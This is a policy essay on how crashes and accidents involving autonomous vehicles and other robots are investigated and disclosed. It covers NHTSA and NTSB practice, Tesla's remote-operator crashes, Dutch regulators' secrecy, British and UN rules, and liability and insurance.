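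The obvious objection is that a party helps to investigate itself. Its engineers know that the findings may affect lawsuits, and they can steer attention away from a weakness without saying anything false. Injured people and their families have no equivalent role in the investigation. In a 2000 study for the NTSB, the research organisation RAND found an inherent conflict of interest where parties may later be defendants, and recommended that the agency draw more on outside experts.

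During the Mountain View investigation, Tesla published claims about the driver's behaviour, and the NTSB removed it as a party. Tesla said it had withdrawn because the rules would have stopped it from giving the public information for more than a year. Tesla still had to answer the agency's requests for evidence.

On balance, the party system seems worth keeping if investigators get a copy of the raw data before the company starts to explain it, and if someone with no stake in the outcome can repeat the decoding. The second condition is hard to meet for most driverless cars because only the developer has the decoding tools.

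### What the public can see

A regulator may have evidence that the public cannot see. NHTSA lets companies claim confidentiality for three fields of a crash report: the name of the software version, whether the vehicle was within the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative describing what happened. If a company makes a proper claim, NHTSA withholds the field until its chief counsel rules on the claim.

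Tesla long asked NHTSA to withhold its crash narratives as confidential business information. In May 2026 unredacted versions became public, and journalists found two crashes in Austin that happened while remote workers were driving. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, which draws on reporting by TechCrunch, describes both. In July 2025 a safety monitor in the car asked for help, and a remote driver took over, sped up, mounted a kerb and hit a metal fence. In January 2026 another remote driver hit a temporary barricade at a construction site at about 9 mph. Neither car had passengers.

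Both crashes were minor, but the narratives changed who appeared to have caused them. Someone reading the redacted reports would have learned that a robotaxi hit a fence and might have blamed its software. Most other robotaxi companies don't let their remote staff drive. Remote driving also raises questions about delays in the video link, which can't be answered from a report on the car's own sensors.

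In July, Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reported that Tesla had submitted four more crash reports, one formally classified as a remote-operator collision. By November, the newsletter writer Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, had counted five interventions by remote operators in the latest data. Motorhead is a persistent critic of Tesla, but anyone can now check the count against the filings.

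Some details in a narrative may be genuine trade secrets, but a competitor would probably gain little from learning that a remote driver hit a fence. NHTSA could ask companies to put technical explanations in a separate field, and could then publish the plain account of the crash.

Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts wrote to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox to ask how often their remote staff intervene. All seven refused to say, according to School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*. Markey did establish that Waymo was the only one of the seven using overseas remote staff, and that many of its agents had no American driving licence. He also found that each company decides for itself how much connection delay is unsafe.

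An operator could reasonably object that a raw count would mislead, because a cautious car that asks for help ten times may be safer than one that asks once and guesses nine times. That is a better reason to publish the count with mileage and the type of request than to publish nothing. The companies could refuse because a senator's letter has no legal force, but a Senate committee can issue subpoenas, and NHTSA could order them to answer. Markey has urged NHTSA to investigate and is drafting legislation.

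In Europe, the dispute is over the evidence behind an approval. In April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that requires constant human attention despite its name. RDW has since encouraged the rest of the EU to accept the system, but it won't publish its reasons for judging the system safe or explain how it measured safety. Through a public-records request, Reuters reporters obtained emails showing that Tesla had pressed for secrecy since late 2024 (Kirkham and Mannes, 2026, *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data Secret*).

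RDW says disclosure would violate Tesla's commercial secrets. It also says it did not rely on Tesla's statistics, which Reuters had found to be inflated, and that it ran extensive tests on tracks and public roads. Specialists in European vehicle-safety law told Reuters that RDW was withholding far too much. Their objection seems strongest for RDW's own test results and pass marks, because publishing how often a car failed to brake in a public authority's test would reveal little about how its software works.

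### British inspectors and the UN regulation

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government appoint inspectors to investigate incidents involving authorised automated vehicles, much as air-accident investigators do for aircraft. They can enter premises, examine and take evidence, and require people to answer questions. Their purpose is to identify and reduce risks, and the Act expressly excludes establishing blame or liability. People may speak more openly to an investigator who isn't building a case against them, but an injured person will still need evidence from elsewhere to prove liability.

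The Act requires safety information from the company responsible for a vehicle's self-driving system and from the licensed operator of a vehicle that has no responsible human on board. Withholding safety information is a crime, and so is giving safety information that is false or misleading. The offence is more serious if someone then dies or suffers serious injury. The rule addresses half-truths like Cruise's report, which described the first impact accurately but left out the dragging. It has not yet been applied to a real case, because the government planned to bring the full scheme into force only in the second half of 2027.

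The UN regulation on automated driving, adopted in June 2026, relies more on the manufacturer. It will probably take effect in early 2027. Under the governing treaty, a new regulation takes effect about six months after the UN notifies the member countries, unless more than a fifth of them object. The earlier regulation on automated lane keeping passed in June 2020 and took effect in January 2021.

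To get approval, a manufacturer must present a structured argument that its system is safe and pass an audit of how it manages safety. Once the vehicles are on the road, it must monitor them and report serious incidents and wider trends to the authority that approved them. An auditor can check whether the company has a procedure for finding and reporting crashes, and might have noticed that Cruise let a paralegal decide alone. But an audit can't confirm that a particular report is complete. The authority needs data from the vehicle to do that.

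| Body | How it gets evidence | What it can do with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NHTSA | Standing crash reports; orders to any person | Order recalls, seek fines |
| NTSB | Subpoenas; help from the companies involved | Publish a probable cause and non-binding recommendations |
| British inspectors | Entry to premises, seizure, questioning | Publish safety findings without assigning blame |
| Approval authority under the UN regulation | Audits, tests and the manufacturer's reports | Grant, restrict or withdraw approval |

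RDW is one of the authorities that could receive reports under the new regulation. If it treats crash data the way it has treated its Tesla review, Europeans may learn less about crashes than Americans can from NHTSA's monthly files, even though European regulators check the cars before they go on sale.

### Robots outside transport

Road vehicles are supervised more closely than other autonomous machines, such as the parcel robot. Suppose the robot knocks over a visitor in the lobby of an American office building. NHTSA's crash order doesn't apply, because the lobby isn't a public road. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) protects workers, not visitors. The Consumer Product Safety Commission covers goods sold to consumers, which a commercial delivery robot probably isn't. The police might take a statement, but unless they suspect a crime, the visitor would have to sue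 to see the robot's records.

Other settings have an investigator with a narrower view:

| Event in the United States | Likely investigator | What may fall outside the investigation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A warehouse robot crushes a worker's hand | OSHA | Near misses; injuries that don't lead to hospital admission, amputation or the loss of an eye need no prompt report |
| A humanoid at home drops a pan of hot oil on its owner | Consumer Product Safety Commission | A mistake by a remote worker or an online AI model, if the robot itself has no defect |
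| An AI-run chemical plant releases a toxic gas | Chemical Safety Board | Spills into a river, spoiled products, and damage with no hazardous release into the air |
| A parcel disappears and nobody is hurt | None | Everything |

In the warehouse accident, OSHA looks first at the employer, which may have rented the robot and know little about its software. OSHA can subpoena the robot's maker or the AI model's provider, but it has to learn that they exist and that their records matter. Neither has to report the accident to OSHA unless it employed the injured person. A staffing agency might employ the worker, and a property fund might own the building.

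Accidents in the home are even harder to investigate. The humanoid's cameras may hold the only recording, and the maker may be able to delete it remotely. Some home humanoids also let a company employee take control for difficult chores, so investigators would have to find out whether a person or the software was operating the robot, as in Tesla's Austin crashes. Manufacturers must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours when they have information suggesting a substantial hazard, but one dropped pan may not meet that test. The commission must also notify the manufacturer and let it comment before publishing information that identifies the product, which delays warnings.

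Plant owners at least expect inspections. The Chemical Safety Board can subpoena records from contractors and software suppliers as well as the plant. Its authority begins when a release into the air causes death, serious injury or substantial property damage. If an AI system put the wrong doses of chemicals in a town's drinking water for several months, health and environmental authorities would investigate instead, using laboratory results and pump logs, but they might not know that an outside company had updated the model.

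None of these bodies is permanently responsible for collecting matching records from the model provider, the machine provider, the operator and the site owner. Several could order some of these parties to cooperate, but by the time an agency has worked out whom to ask, the site owner may have overwritten its footage. A modest reform would let agencies order any company to preserve its records for, say, 90 days after a reported injury. Preserving records doesn't disclose them, so such an order raises fewer concerns about trade secrets than a demand to hand over the data. The agencies could decide later which of them should read the records.

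### Courts, insurers and the cost of checking

If no agency acts, a lawsuit is often the only way to compel several companies to produce evidence. American courts can order disclosure even from companies that aren't being sued. The Benavides family eventually obtained Tesla's data through a lawsuit, but it took years and outside technical help. The expense is justified after a death but not for a missing parcel, and the case of the visitor with a sprained wrist is somewhere in between.

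Federal law bars the NTSB's probable-cause reports from use as evidence in civil suits for damages, although its investigators' factual findings can be admissible. This bar makes it easier for companies to cooperate with the NTSB. Crash reports that companies file with NHTSA lack this protection, so their lawyers will tend to write them with future lawsuits in mind.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive takes a more direct approach. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software as a product. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective, although the manufacturer can try to rebut this. This means an operator gains much less by claiming to have lost its log. The court must still protect trade secrets,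 and the presumption puts no pressure on a building owner who has the corridor footage.

Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, when a car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer compensates the injured person, then tries to recover the money from whoever was responsible. This leaves the insurer, rather than the victim, to prove whether the sensor, the software or a remote worker was at fault, and the insurer has engineers, lawyers and many similar claims to learn from. The insurer needs the data to do this, so a policy should require the operator to preserve records and hand them over. Insurers of warehouse or delivery robots could write the same condition into their policies without waiting for a new law.

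However, an insurer may prefer an explanation that shifts the cost to the robot's maker, and it has little reason to publish a fault it discovers. It will also leave small claims unexamined. If a $50 parcel is reported lost and an investigation would cost $5,000, the insurer will pay the claim and never find out whether the robot delivered the parcel. Random checks on a few such claims would still reveal recurring faults.

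Nearly every checker in these arrangements depends on the companies it checks. NHTSA waits for their reports and the NTSB borrows their engineers. In European vehicle approval, the manufacturer pays for the tests and can often choose which country to apply to. Three weeks before DMV staff suspended Cruise, they had counted on the company to point out anything important in a video. According to Quinn Emanuel's report for Cruise, a Cruise vice-president wrote to colleagues after an angry meeting with DMV staff that regulators "rely on us a lot more than we anticipate".

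Regulators can't remove this dependence completely, because nobody else knows the machines as well. They could reduce it by charging every operator a fee and choosing the auditors themselves, so that no auditor needs to please a client. They could also require each developer to deposit the tools for reading its logs before its machines enter service, when regulators can deny it a permit for refusing.
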